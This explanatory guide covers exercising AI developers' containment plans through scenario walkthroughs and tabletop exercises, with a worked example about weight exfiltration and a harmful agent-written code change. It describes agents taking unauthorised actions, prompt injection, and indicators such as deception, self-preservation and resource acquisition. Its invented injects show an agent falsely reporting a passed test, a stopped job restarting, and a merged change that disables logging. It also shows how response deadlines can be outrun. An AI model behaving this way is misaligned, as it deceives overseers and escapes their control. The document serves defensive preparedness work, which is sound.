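# Tabletop exercises and scenario walkthroughs for testing written AI containment plans

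## What a containment plan is, and what it means to exercise one

A containment plan is a document in which an AI developer states which controls limit a misbehaving AI model, and who does what when those controls trigger or fail. As with a hospital's disaster plan, staff write it in calm conditions, and years pass before a real event tests most of its clauses. Organisations with such plans therefore rehearse them. In a scenario walkthrough, one or more people work through the plan for a single event, such as a copy of the model leaving the developer's network, and cite the clause that governs each step. In a tabletop exercise, the people named in the plan tell a facilitator how they would respond as a scenario unfolds, and nobody touches a live system.

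The subject became pressing in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents are models that can use tools and act on their own over many steps. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of those incidents affected an outside party. The writer thinks the total is probably above 80, but that figure is a personal tally and deserves less weight than the disclosed cases.

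### The controls, and the text that joins them

A containment plan typically combines five kinds of control. Access control determines which people, programs and AI agents may reach which files, tools and machines. The usual rule is least privilege, which gives each only the access its task needs. Code review requires a second person to read a software change before it goes into use, whether a human or an AI agent wrote it. Network segmentation divides the developer's computers into zones and restricts traffic between them and to the internet, often with an allowlist, a list of the only permitted destinations. Monitoring records what agents and machines do and raises an alert when the record matches a warning pattern. Human response covers what people do after an alert. An engineer answers it, a manager can stop a training run, and a lawyer calls an affected company.

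Many of these measures protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model somewhere else. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a set of ten voluntary practices from three US agencies: the technical standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. In it, the agencies tell developers to pay particular attention to channels for copying weights. Exfiltration is the unauthorised movement of weights, credentials or other data out of the environment meant to hold them.

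Good engineers test each of these controls separately. But a containment plan also depends on the controls and the people working together, in the right order and fast enough. An alert at three in the morning is of little use if the only person with authority to act on it is asleep and has no deputy. Tests of the monitoring software would not reveal this problem, because the software worked correctly.

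### What a testable clause contains

A clause can fail a test only if it commits someone to something. Six parts do most of that work: a trigger, an action, a decision right, a deadline, a tool and a fallback. Consider this invented clause, of a kind familiar from corporate security policies:

> If monitoring detects anomalous model behaviour, the security team will promptly isolate affected systems and inform leadership as appropriate.

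It reads well. It covers detection, response and escalation in one sentence, and a reviewer with forty pages to get through would probably let it pass. Here is a version that commits the developer to more:

> If the network gateway records more than 20 GB leaving the training cluster within ten minutes, the on-call security engineer closes the cluster's outside connection within 15 minutes of the alert, using the isolation command in the network console. The engineer needs no further approval. If the console does not respond, the data-centre shift lead unplugs the link.

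| Part | What it settles | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The observable condition that starts the response | "Anomalous" behaviour, with no measure | More than 20 GB outbound in ten minutes |
| Action | What someone then does | Isolate "affected systems", unnamed | Close the training cluster's outside connection |
| Decision right | Which role may take the decision | A whole team, with no stated authority | The on-call security engineer, alone |
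| Deadline | How long the action may take | "Promptly" | 15 minutes from the alert |
| Tool | The means of carrying it out | None | The isolation command in the network console |
| Fallback | What happens if the tool or the person fails | None | The shift lead unplugs the link |

The second version may still be a bad clause, but anyone can now check it. Traffic just above the threshold runs at about 2 GB a minute, so 20 GB have left when the alert fires and another 30 GB leave before the deadline expires. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 200 GB. An engineer could therefore follow the clause exactly and still lose a quarter of the model. The developer may or may not find that loss acceptable, but it can now debate a specific figure, which the word "promptly" did not provide. The fallback is also incomplete because it covers a dead console but not an engineer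 who does not answer.

That last gap is a missing response, an event in the scenario for which the plan prescribes no action. The first version has a different fault, an unowned decision, which is one that the scenario requires but the plan authorises nobody to make. Suppose the affected system is a cluster in the middle of a training run that has already cost millions of dollars, and the plan doesn't specify whether the security team may cut it off or whose permission it needs. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers through security incidents, advises organisations to settle such matters beforehand in a containment decision tree, which should show what they can isolate without breaking production and what harm doing nothing would cause. If nobody decides and the plan has no default, the agent keeps running.

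Either kind of fault becomes a finding once someone writes down the fault, the relevant clause of the plan, who is responsible for fixing it, and a date for retesting. The after-action report contains the findings and anything else learned from the exercise.

### What each kind of test touches

Two US guides supply most of the vocabulary. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) was written for organisations with plans for computer failures and security incidents. The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) is the Federal Emergency Management Agency's (FEMA) doctrine for all kinds of emergency exercises. Both are older than the AI systems at issue. NIST's publication record lists no revision of the first guide since September 2006, and FEMA released the revised HSEEP on 5 February 2020 (*NIMS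 Alert 03-20*, 2020).

Grance and colleagues reserve the word "test" for systems and "exercise" for plans. A test measures whether a system or component works, in conditions as close to normal operation as possible. Their examples are cutting the power to a machine and timing a chain of emergency telephone calls to see whether it finishes within its limit. An exercise simulates an emergency to check a plan. It may be a tabletop, which is discussion only, or a functional exercise, in which staff perform their duties in a simulated operating environment.

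HSEEP divides exercises more finely, into seven types. Seminars, workshops, tabletops and games are discussion-based. Drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises are operations-based, meaning they include some real-time response, such as mobilising people. HSEEP uses "drill" only for an exercise of a single function. A drill of a containment plan is live if people or systems carry out the response, whether it involves one engineer stopping one workload or the whole company.

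Neither guide lists scenario walkthroughs or red-teaming as exercise types. The comparison below adds both, along with plain document review.

| Method | Touches | Can find | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review | Text, in the order of its clauses | Contradictions, undefined terms, outdated names | How the clauses combine during an event |
| Scenario walkthrough | Text, in the order of an event | Missing responses, unowned decisions, deadlines that do not add up | Whether people know the plan and the tools work |
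| Tabletop exercise | Text and people | Staff who misread their role, or two who each expect the other to decide | Whether the tools work and how long real actions take |
| Live drill | People and systems | Broken tools, expired permissions, true response times | Events other than the one drilled |
| Red-teaming | Systems | Controls that give way under deliberate attack | What the organisation does afterwards |

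Document review and the scenario walkthrough cover the same material, and the same person may do both, but the order in which they take the plan's clauses differs. A reviewer reads the clause on network isolation on page 12 and the clause on who may halt training on page 31, and finds each sensible. An event such as the transfer above requires both clauses within a few minutes, so the person stepping through it has to notice whether they work together.

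A tabletop adds people, who can reveal errors in the plan, such as a named deputy who left the company in spring, but can also fill gaps in it without noticing. For example, an experienced engineer who hears that the console is dead will say she would ring the data centre, and the discussion moves on even though no clause tells anyone to do so. Unless somebody keeps asking for the clause, a tabletop with capable participants may make a poor plan look better than it is.

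Finding faults is only one purpose of a tabletop. HSEEP also lists general awareness, a better understanding of roles, and changes in perceptions, so an exercise can achieve those aims and leave every defect in the plan uncorrected. Some exercises have no clear aim. Brian Donohue of Daylight Security, a security firm, told IT Brew reporter Hurley that many organisers hold one because they heard it was a good idea, and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with no measurable outcome.

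Red-teaming is the method that outsiders most often confuse with an exercise. A red team attacks a control on purpose to learn whether it holds. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, describes red-teaming as a time-bound evaluation of the risks an AI system poses, and a tabletop as a 60-minute role-play in which participants face decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. A developer needs both, because even a strong red-team result does not show who would respond if a control failed.

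People don't always use the names for types of exercise consistently. Grance and colleagues note that some call any discussion-based exercise a tabletop, so it is worth checking what the participants in a study of "exercises" did before relying on the label.

### Control incidents, near-misses and the source of the trouble

NIST, NSA and CISA have officially defined the event that a containment plan is for. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order directs US federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, where others write AI, so the agencies' term is "SI control incident". They define it as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to define the scope of the task or to ensure human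 oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

The definition covers more than computer break-ins. The agencies' examples include unauthorised messages to outside parties, financial transactions and movement of physical machinery. A plan that addresses only network traffic would have no response to an agent that emails a stranger or places an order. The plan's author also has to specify when the plan takes effect, because "significant" is too vague to serve as a trigger. The agencies advise developers to set their own indicators and severity scores, and list severity scoring as an area for future work.

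The agencies' definition excludes events caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. If the agent obeys, the agencies treat its actions as instructed. TechRadar's contributor calls this a blind spot for the affected companies, which suffer the same damage either way. The exclusion is reasonable for sorting causes afterwards, but it would work poorly as a trigger for a containment plan. An engineer who sees an agent using credentials it should not have cannot tell in the first ten minutes whether someone instructed it to, and waiting to find out would delay containment.

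NIST, NSA and CISA write that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in ordinary cybersecurity a system or its information is the target. This view is recent. An earlier CISA exercise on AI incidents, reported by SecurityWeek, concerned events that jeopardise the AI system itself or the systems and information connected with it. The categories overlap, since an agent that breaks into another company's computers causes a cybersecurity incident there, but they put different demands on a plan.

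A defender who shuts out an outside attacker loses little, because the attacker should never have had access. An agent in a control incident, by contrast, is using credentials, tools and computing power that the developer gave it for a job the developer wants done. Containing it means stopping the developer's own work, perhaps an expensive training run, over what may turn out to be a false alarm. It therefore matters a great deal who the containment plan authorizes to make that decision, since that person may have the most reason to hesitate.

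Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop said that isolating a single machine, the usual first step, may not stop an AI agent because it can reach many tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also warned that agents may fail faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST now plans to revise its main incident-response guidance. These are practitioners' judgements, and neither report gives measurements to support them, but they bear directly on any clause that gives a human 15 minutes to respond.

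Finally, the developer may have to tell others that its own system harmed them. Like any organisation under attack, a developer whose agent has entered somebody else's network has to decide how to protect itself, but it also has to decide who contacts the victim, how soon, and with what evidence. A plan adapted from an ordinary security policy may have no clause for these further decisions.

### The question to settle

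Grance and colleagues state that exercises help to identify gaps and inconsistencies in plans, and HSEEP lists recommended revisions to plans among the outcomes of a tabletop. Both are manuals for people who have already decided to hold exercises, and their statements are not measurements of how well exercises work. Exercises take hours of senior staff time, so if a second careful reader would find the same faults in an afternoon, the developer should hire the reader instead.

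A fair test of what stepping through an event reveals about a containment plan that reading does not would give two groups the same plan and the same amount of time. One group would read the plan, and the other would step through events. Someone would then check which of the reported faults are real and count those that only one group found. Even if the second group clearly did better, this would not settle whether exercises find the faults that matter in an incident. The real faults they find may never matter in one, and the fault that does may lie in a scenario nobody thought to write.

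## How a scenario walkthrough is run

A walkthrough can reveal only the faults that participants run into while following its scenario, so most of the work is preparation. The organiser settles on one version of the plan to test, lists its claims and the roles it names, chooses scenarios, writes the injects (new information, such as an alert or a phone call, that participants receive during the exercise) and gathers the people who hold those roles. The group then runs the scenario, and someone records the findings. The plan's owner repairs the text, and the group runs the scenario again on the repaired version.

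One or two people can do every step at a desk except seating the role-holders. Bringing the role-holders into the room turns the walkthrough into a tabletop exercise, which is a much larger job. Grance and colleagues allow at least a month to plan a simple tabletop and three months for a complex one, and two to eight hours to hold it. It makes sense to do the desk version first, to catch simple errors such as an outdated phone number before senior staff take part.

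### Fixing the text and listing what it claims

Plans change often, and the documents they refer to, such as contact lists and step-by-step instructions for engineers, tend to change even more often. The organiser therefore saves a numbered, dated copy of the plan and all of these documents. Otherwise a participant may answer from a draft that never took effect, and nobody can tell afterwards which wording failed.

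The organiser makes three lists from this copy: the actions someone commits to take ("the on-call engineer suspends the workload"), the facts the plan relies on ("all traffic from the training cluster passes through the network gateway"), and the roles, each with its current holder and deputy. Making these lists already exposes some faults, such as a role that has been vacant since a reorganisation. The list of facts should include those the plan's author never wrote down because they seemed obvious, commonly that the staff chat system works during an incident and that the on-call engineer can log in from home.

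### Where scenarios come from

Real incidents are the easiest scenarios to defend to a sceptical manager, because nobody can call them far-fetched. The incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026 provide plenty of material, but a developer's own near-misses are better because they involve its own tools and staff. A real incident is a weaker test if the plan has been revised since, because the revised plan will usually cope with it. Participants may also remember how the incident ended, so the organiser should change the details that would let them recognise it.

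The organiser can get beyond the last incident by taking the list of facts the plan assumes and writing, for each one, an event in which it is false. If the plan assumes that the on-call engineer answers within ten minutes, in the scenario she doesn't answer. If it assumes that all traffic passes through the gateway, an outside company phones to report traffic that the gateway never recorded.

Negating one assumption at a time makes the cause clear when the response breaks down. It also keeps the number of scenarios manageable. A plan with 12 assumptions yields 12 scenarios, but 66 if the organiser negates them in pairs. Real emergencies do break several assumptions together, however, and the UK Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) recommends "compounding" problems that arise from planning assumptions and known risks. A reasonable compromise is to test every assumption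 singly at the desk and save a few difficult pairs for the tabletop.

Organisers can start from ready-made exercises on AI incidents published by CISA and French officials. The Cabinet Office advises planners to weigh the effort of writing a tailored scenario against what it would add. A tailored scenario usually adds a lot for a containment plan, because a generic one can't refer to the plan's own thresholds, tools and job titles.

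### Guide words and unsafe control actions

An organiser who relies on imagination alone will write only the scenarios that come to mind easily. Engineers have more methodical ways to identify possible failures, and two of them work well for written plans.

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team takes one part of a plant at a time and combines what should happen there with a guide word. For example, combining "flow" with "no" gives "no flow". The team then asks what could cause that, what would follow and whether the existing protections are adequate. The standard guide to the method, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), covers preparation, examination sessions, documentation and follow-up. Rausand (2005) lists a variant, the procedure HAZOP, for reviewing procedures or sequences of operations. This is close to what is needed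 to test a containment plan, because the parts of the plan are actions by people.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and learns from feedback what the process is doing. As Thomas (2020) sets out the method, an analyst defines the losses to prevent, draws the controllers and their lines of command, identifies the commands that could be unsafe, and works out how each might come about. Thomas (2013) distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action:

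- nobody gives a command that safety requires;
- somebody gives an unsafe command;
- a potentially safe command comes too early or too late (the 2020 version adds "out of order");
- a command stops too soon or applies for too long.

Both methods work on a single clause. The example below applies them to "the on-call engineer suspends the workload", using invented events described as an operator would see them.

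| Prompt | What goes wrong | Event for the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP: no | Nobody suspends the workload | The alert arrives at 03:00 and the on-call phone goes to voicemail |
| HAZOP: more | The engineer suspends too much | The whole cluster halts, including the monitoring service that shares it |
| HAZOP: late | The suspension comes after the damage | The engineer sees the alert after 40 minutes, when the transfer has finished |
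| HAZOP: other than | The engineer suspends something else | Two jobs have almost the same name, and the one in the alert is still running |
| STPA: not given | The command never takes effect | The console rejects the engineer's expired permission |
| STPA: given but unsafe | The suspension itself does harm | The agent was halfway through updating a customer's database, which is now inconsistent |
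| STPA: wrong time or order | The suspension precedes a step it should follow | The job's memory disappears before anyone has copied it for the investigators |
| STPA: too short or too long | The suspension ends wrongly | The scheduler restarts the job after 30 minutes, or the job stays frozen for nine days because nobody may release it |

Both methods cover "no" and "late". STPA also covers the case where the engineer does exactly what the clause requires and causes harm by doing so. It includes the whole suspension through to its end, whereas a reviewer using only these four guide words might stop the analysis when the workload halts. HAZOP's "other than" quickly leads a reviewer to the simple mistake of stopping the wrong job, which an analyst considering commands in the abstract could miss.

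STPA goes further into causes, which matters for the repair. Thomas (2025) lists several ways an unsafe control action can arise: the controller's picture of the process may be wrong, feedback may be missing or delayed, a second controller may give a conflicting command, or two controllers may fail to communicate. In the first row of the table, these causes lead to different scenarios. The engineer may see a dashboard that wrongly shows the job as already stopped, or she may never receive the alert. She may also suspend the job, and a research manager who doesn't know about the alert may then restart it. Naming a deputy would fix the unanswered phone but would not prevent any of these failures.

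Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied the method to AI systems in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* and produced prompts for finding such causes. They stress that hazards can arise even when an AI system operates exactly as its developers trained it. However, their framework covers a simple control system in operation, and they exclude systems with several AI agents and those where humans and AI share the controller's job. The Hugging Face break-in involved more than one agent, so an organiser can still use the four kinds of unsafe action but has to draw the extra controllers without help from the framework. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) has an appendix of example tables that show the method applied to other systems.

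Systematic methods produce far more material than a group can discuss. A plan with 25 action clauses and eight prompts per clause gives 200 deviations, which would take almost 17 hours to discuss at five minutes each. Two people can review them at a desk in a few days, discard those that the plan clearly handles or that couldn't happen, and keep a handful for the tabletop.

### Published taxonomies of loss of control

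*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) reviews 130 works and extracts 12 concrete scenarios in which people might lose control of an AI system. It compares them by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. It also defines three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience below the level that US agencies treat as a national event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but not impossible to contain. "Strict" loss of control ends in human extinction.

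A single developer's containment plan mostly covers deviations and how to stop them from escalating, so participants would have no clause to cite in a scenario that starts after an irreversible catastrophe. Exercise writers can directly use Apollo Research's advice on reducing risk, which includes considering every action that a tool given to an AI system could enable. Going through an agent's tools this way produces scenarios that fit the developer's actual set-up.

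Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidental loss of control, for example when many agents interact faster than people can supervise them, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control. He recommends automatic circuit-breakers for accidents and a planned series of escalating measures against an adversary. These measures fall into three classes of severity. The upper two involve shutting down national networks or power supplies, which no company could order. A developer's plan operates in the lowest class, which includes automated kill switches and targeted isolation.

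The first alert won't show which of the two caused it, so a good scenario can have two versions that open the same way and diverge after an hour. If the plan requires people to know the cause before they act, both versions will stall at the same point. Gruetzemacher also observes that lifting containment before neutralising the threat leaves everyone facing the original danger again. Many exercises end when the workload stops, so the organiser should add at least one inject about who may restart it and on what evidence.

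Warning signs are closer to what an exercise writer needs for an inject. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competent pursuit of a goal nobody intended) and drift in a model's behaviour over time. Several of these describe a motive or an explanation, which no one on call can observe, so the writer has to translate them into something that would appear on a screen or in an inbox, as in these invented examples.

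| Indicator | A matching inject | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | The finance team asks who ordered 40 cloud machines on a research account | Whether a billing query ever reaches the security team |
| Deception | An agent's report lists a test as passed, but the test server has no record of it | Whether a false report counts as a trigger |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Ten minutes after an engineer stops a job, the job list shows it as running | Who checks that a suspension has held |
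| Drift | Complaints about ignored instructions double over six weeks, without a single alert | Whether a slow change can meet any trigger at all |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. The scale is less useful as a trigger, because an on-call engineer needs a threshold for the system in front of her, and several of the levels depend on events across many deployments, such as "multiple production incidents showing consistent patterns".

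### Writing the injects

According to Grance and colleagues, each inject should specify when it arrives, who sends it, who receives it, how it is delivered, and its exact text. They describe this format for functional exercises, but it works equally well in tabletop exercises. For example, at 14:10 the on-call security engineer receives an automated page from the network gateway that reads "23 GB outbound from training cluster in last ten minutes".

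Grance and colleagues recommend that the organiser list the expected response beside each event. For a walkthrough, it helps to add a column with the number of the clause that should govern each response, and to hide this column from the participants. An organiser who can't fill in a clause number has found a response missing from the plan before the session is scheduled.

Short scenarios work better than elaborate ones. Grance and colleagues warn that participants given a long, detailed story spend their time dissecting it. In an AI exercise, machine-learning engineers could spend hours arguing about whether a model could really do what the scenario describes. Injects limited to what an operator would see, such as the 23 GB recorded at the gateway, avoid most of this argument because someone has to respond whatever the cause.

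The early injects should be ambiguous. If a scenario opens with "a model has escaped", participants do not have to decide whether to invoke the plan, which is the hardest decision. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and advised developers to set escalation protocols and exercise them regularly. A better opening is an unexplained bill or a mildly odd log entry, after which the organiser records how many injects pass before somebody cites the plan's trigger. The Cabinet Office describes a form of optimism bias in which responders take a lack of reports about a problem as confirmation that there is no problem. Organisers can test for this bias with an inject in which the monitoring system reports nothing because it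 has stopped recording.

Some injects should remove people and tools. Hurley reports that Betsy Soehren Jones, who runs exercises for energy companies, has a favourite inject in which the chief information officer is stuck in a lift. A key person who is in the room may be able to answer every question, so the facilitator should sometimes tell them to stay silent for half an hour. Their deputy then has to work from the document alone.

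Participants learn little from a scenario that is too easy or too hard. The Cabinet Office says that an exercise demonstrating a perfect plan "suggests you wasted the opportunity to exercise something else". If the network, the phones and the entire management team are all lost in the first minute, the participants learn only that they lose. Organisers learn more if they increase the pressure in stages until the response fails, and record the stage at which it failed. The Cabinet Office's format for "stress tests" supports this approach. In each turn, one group of players introduces a problem, the responders explain how they would handle it, and the first group challenges their answer.

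### Seating people and setting the criteria

The participants should be the people named in the plan, including deputies, even if others know more. Grance and colleagues suggest that senior and operational staff first hold separate exercises, because their responsibilities differ, and then a combined one to check coordination. For containment plans, the combined session is probably the most valuable. An engineer may believe she needs a director's approval to stop a training run, while the director believes the engineer has already stopped it. Neither belief is likely to come out if only one of them is in the room.

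Two further people run the session: a facilitator, who leads the discussion, and a data collector, who records what happens. Grance and colleagues want both to know the plan thoroughly. The plan's author usually knows it best but makes a poor facilitator, because authors read their intended meaning into vague wording. The Cabinet Office notes that participants may need independent, expert facilitation, because teams can become "too ready to accept their own optimistic rationalisations". A colleague from another department who has spent a few days studying the plan is independent enough for most purposes and costs less than a consultant. The author can take part under the same rules as the other participants.

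The organiser also writes down the success criteria beforehand, such as "within 20 minutes of the first alert, someone with the decision right orders the suspension and cites the clause that permits it". Grance and colleagues recommend setting criteria early so that the data collector knows what to capture. Early criteria also help because a group that has just spent three hours together will be inclined to call almost any outcome a success. Hurley's article mentions response time and proper escalation paths as possible measures. When the exercise is a test of the document, the organiser should also count the steps for which participants found no clause.

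### The questions at every inject

When an inject arrives, the facilitator asks the same questions each time:

1. What exactly is visible at this moment?
2. Who sees it?
3. Which clause applies?
4. Who decides?
5. By when?
6. With what tool?
7. What happens if that person or tool is absent?

These follow the six parts of a testable clause, but the first two make the group start from the event. A precise trigger can still refer to a number that appears only on a dashboard nobody watches at weekends.

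The on-call engineer sees the page about 23 GB and cites the clause on closing the cluster's outside connection, which specifies who decides, by when and with what tool. So far, all her answers come from the plan. The facilitator then says that the console isn't responding. Under the clause's fallback, the data-centre shift lead unplugs the link, so the engineer reaches for her phone. The facilitator asks how she knows who is on shift. She knows because she has worked there for six years and usually has lunch with him, but the contact list attached to the plan still gives his predecessor's mobile number.

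In a real event her answer would probably work, but in the exercise it counts as a gap because an answer must cite the plan's text. When nobody can point to a clause, the data collector records what the person would do and marks it as improvised, and the scenario continues. This is stricter than the usual practice. Grance and colleagues let discussion develop naturally, with prompts from the facilitator when it flags. That suits an exercise meant to familiarise people with their roles, but it is a bad way to test a document because capable people fill its gaps as they talk.

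Some exercise professionals already look for improvisation. Howard Foard of the consultancy Booz Allen told Hurley that a technical team's objective might be to practise documented procedures while identifying "ad hoc or improvised actions". The facilitator needs to explain beforehand that recording an improvised action is not a criticism of the person who took it. Otherwise participants will start to pretend that vague clauses in the plan cover what they did.

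A clause can satisfy the rule without prescribing a specific action. This matters because no plan can prescribe every action, and a team that tries to write one will produce a document too long to use in an emergency. "The duty manager decides whether to restart the workload, using her own judgement, and records her reasons" is a legitimate clause because it settles who decides. The rule exposes places where the organisation relies on judgement without having chosen to, and the plan's owner may well respond by authorising that judgement in a single sentence.

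The data collector should also note when a clause clearly applies but participants say they would ignore it. If three experienced engineers all say they would never wait for a required written approval, either they need training or the clause is wrong, and the exercise alone may not show which.

### Recording the findings

Most faults that a walkthrough exposes belong to one of five classes. The examples are again invented.

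| Class | How to recognise it | Example | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing response | No clause applies to the event | An outside company reports the developer's agent on its network, and the plan covers only internal alerts | Add a clause |
| Unowned decision | Someone must decide, and no role has the authority | Nobody may stop a training run that belongs to another department | Name a role and a deputy |
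| Conflicting clauses | Two clauses apply and can't both be followed | One requires an immediate power cut, another requires a copy of the machine's memory | Rank them, or fix their order |
| Impossible timing | The permitted steps add up to more than the permitted total | 30 minutes to acknowledge, 30 to approve and 15 to isolate, against a promise of containment within an hour | Shorten or remove a step |
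| Unchecked reliance | The response depends on a tool or fact that nobody has verified | The isolation command dates from before the last network upgrade | Test it on the real system |

Impossible timing is easy to overlook because the numbers are often many pages apart. In the table's example, the steps can take 75 minutes even if everyone meets their deadlines, which is longer than the 60 minutes promised in the plan's summary. Unchecked reliance is the only class that discussion can't resolve. The group can only record that it doesn't know whether the command works and refer the question to someone who can run a test or a live drill.

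Straight after the session, the facilitator asks the participants what went well and which parts of the plan need changing. CISA's (2020) facilitator handbook also recommends a separate meeting for the facilitators and evaluators to reconcile conflicting accounts and each name three strengths and three areas for improvement. Separate notes matter because two observers often disagree about whether a participant cited a clause or only sounded as if they had. Three of each is a sensible number for a summary to senior management, but the list of findings should be complete.

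The organiser should restrict who can read the complete list of findings, because it shows exactly where the containment plan doesn't work. The Cabinet Office accepts that evaluation results may need a restricted readership. The script also needs protection, at least until the session is over, and the template for the State of Oregon's *Facilitator Handbook* forbids its distribution to anyone outside the planning team. An AI developer's own agents may have access to the company's document store, so the developer should keep the list where no agent covered by the plan can read it, and out of any documents the company might use for training. Each person responsible for a repair needs only their own finding, so restricting the full list need not delay repairs.

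Exercise messages can also cause trouble if they reach people who aren't taking part. For example, a forwarded email about stolen model weights could lead someone to start a real shutdown. The usual precaution, described by the Cabinet Office, is to begin every inject with a prominent warning such as "exercise – exercise – exercise".

### Repairing the plan and running it again

CISA's handbook for exercise planners (2023) lists 14 steps. The last three are to draft the after-action report and improvement plan, hold a meeting about them, and finalise and distribute them. A containment plan needs another step because any new clause is untested, so each finding stays open until someone has run the scenario on the new wording.

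The rerun should include a few earlier scenarios that the plan handled well, because a repair can introduce new problems. Suppose the repair gives the on-call engineer authority to stop any training run. The decision now has an owner, but if another clause still requires the research director's approval, the two clauses conflict. Programmers rerun old tests after every change for the same reason. Repeating five scenarios at a desk takes perhaps an afternoon, and only changes that affect several roles need the full group again.

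Participants now know the scenario, so if they respond faster the second time, they may be remembering the answers. The organiser should therefore change the surface details or run the exercise with their deputies. Requiring participants to cite the text also helps, because even those who remember the right action must find the clause that prescribes it. After that, Grance and colleagues advise repeating exercises periodically and whenever the plan or the organisation changes. An AI developer also has reason to repeat the exercise when it introduces a new model with new tools, even if the plan is unchanged, because some of the facts the plan relies on may no longer be true.

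## A worked example: one plan, three scenarios

The example that follows is invented, and every figure in it without a named source is an assumption. An AI developer runs a coding agent, a model that writes and changes the company's software, and keeps the weights of its newest model on the same internal network. The containment plan for the agent has eight clauses:

1. The agent has the least access its tasks need. Each system's owner approves any extension.
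2. One human reviews every change before it merges into the company's shared code.
3. The agent has no outbound network access, except to a package mirror (a server with copies of public software libraries).
4. The on-call engineer answers alerts within 60 minutes.
5. She escalates serious cases to leadership, who answer within 30 minutes.
6. Affected workloads will be suspended.
7. Credentials will be revoked.
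8. The security team reviews the incident within 14 days.

The plan is respectable. Its access and network clauses closely follow the least privilege and allowlisting that NIST, NSA and CISA recommend. The agencies also recommend a policy that sets out "intended responses to defined scenarios", but the plan has controls and deadlines without any scenarios.

Two employees sit at a desk and walk through the plan for three scenarios. At each step they ask the seven questions a facilitator would ask, and they accept only answers that cite a clause. They also assume that everyone acts exactly at the deadline. Staff would probably be faster, but the plan requires only that they meet the deadline.

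### An unexplained transfer on a Saturday night

At 23:00 on a Saturday, the on-call engineer receives an automated alert that data is leaving the storage system that holds the weights, at 200 MB a second, for an address nobody recognises. The weights occupy 1 TB, or 1,000,000 MB, so a full copy takes 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. If the transfer began when the alert was sent, the engineer has that long to stop it.

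| Time | Event | Governing clause | Weights gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:00 | The alert reaches the on-call engineer's phone | 4 | None |
| 00:00 | She answers it, at the limit of her 60 minutes, and calls leadership | 4 and 5 | 72% |
| 00:23 | The transfer finishes | None | 100% |
| 00:30 | Leadership answers, at the limit of its 30 minutes | 5 | 100% |

Everyone has complied with the plan, but the weights are gone because the two deadlines add up to 90 minutes and the copy takes only 83.

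Cutting ten minutes from one of the deadlines would not be enough to fix the plan. Clause 5 requires leadership only to answer, not to decide anything. Clause 6 states that affected workloads "will be suspended" without specifying who will suspend them or by when. Suppose the copy took three hours instead. At 00:30 a vice-president picks up the phone and asks the engineer what she wants to do. She wants to suspend the agent's jobs and cut the storage system's connection. The plan doesn't specify whether she or the vice-president may do this, or whether they need the head of research, whose experiments would stop too. The response time is therefore 90 minutes plus however long they take to agree on who is allowed to act.

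The pair notice three other problems along the way. One is that clause 3 describes a network in which the transfer can't happen, and gives no instructions for when that description is wrong. The clause could even slow the response, because an engineer who trusts it has good reason to suspect a faulty monitor or an undocumented backup. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to find misconfigurations frequently, so a clause that forbids traffic needs a companion clause with instructions for when that traffic appears.

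Clause 7, like clause 6, doesn't say who should act. It also depends on whether revoking a credential ends a transfer that is already running or only prevents the next one. Neither employee knows, so they record the question for someone who can test it. Stopping a job may also erase its working memory, which the security team will want when it reviews the incident up to 14 days later. The plan has no clause requiring anyone to save a copy first.

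If the on-call engineer answers her page in five minutes and the vice-president answers in another five, only 12% of the weights have left by the time they speak. The developer loses nothing by writing these shorter times into the plan if, as a manager might object, no engineer would really take an hour. If the developer hesitates because people may be asleep or away from their phones, then an hour's delay is a real possibility, and the plan has to work when it happens.

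### A harmful change from three weeks ago

On a Tuesday, an engineer investigating something else finds that a change merged 21 days earlier disabled a logging check, which confirms that the company's systems are recording what the agent does. The agent wrote the change and a human reviewer approved it, as clause 2 requires. The agent has since made 214 merges, and the company plans to release the software containing them to customers on Thursday.

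The engineer can't tell whether this is sabotage or a mistake, and for the next two days it makes little difference. She can restore the check in a few minutes, but it's harder to decide what to do about the other 214 changes, which passed the same kind of review as the harmful one. Clause 2 applies to a change only until it merges.

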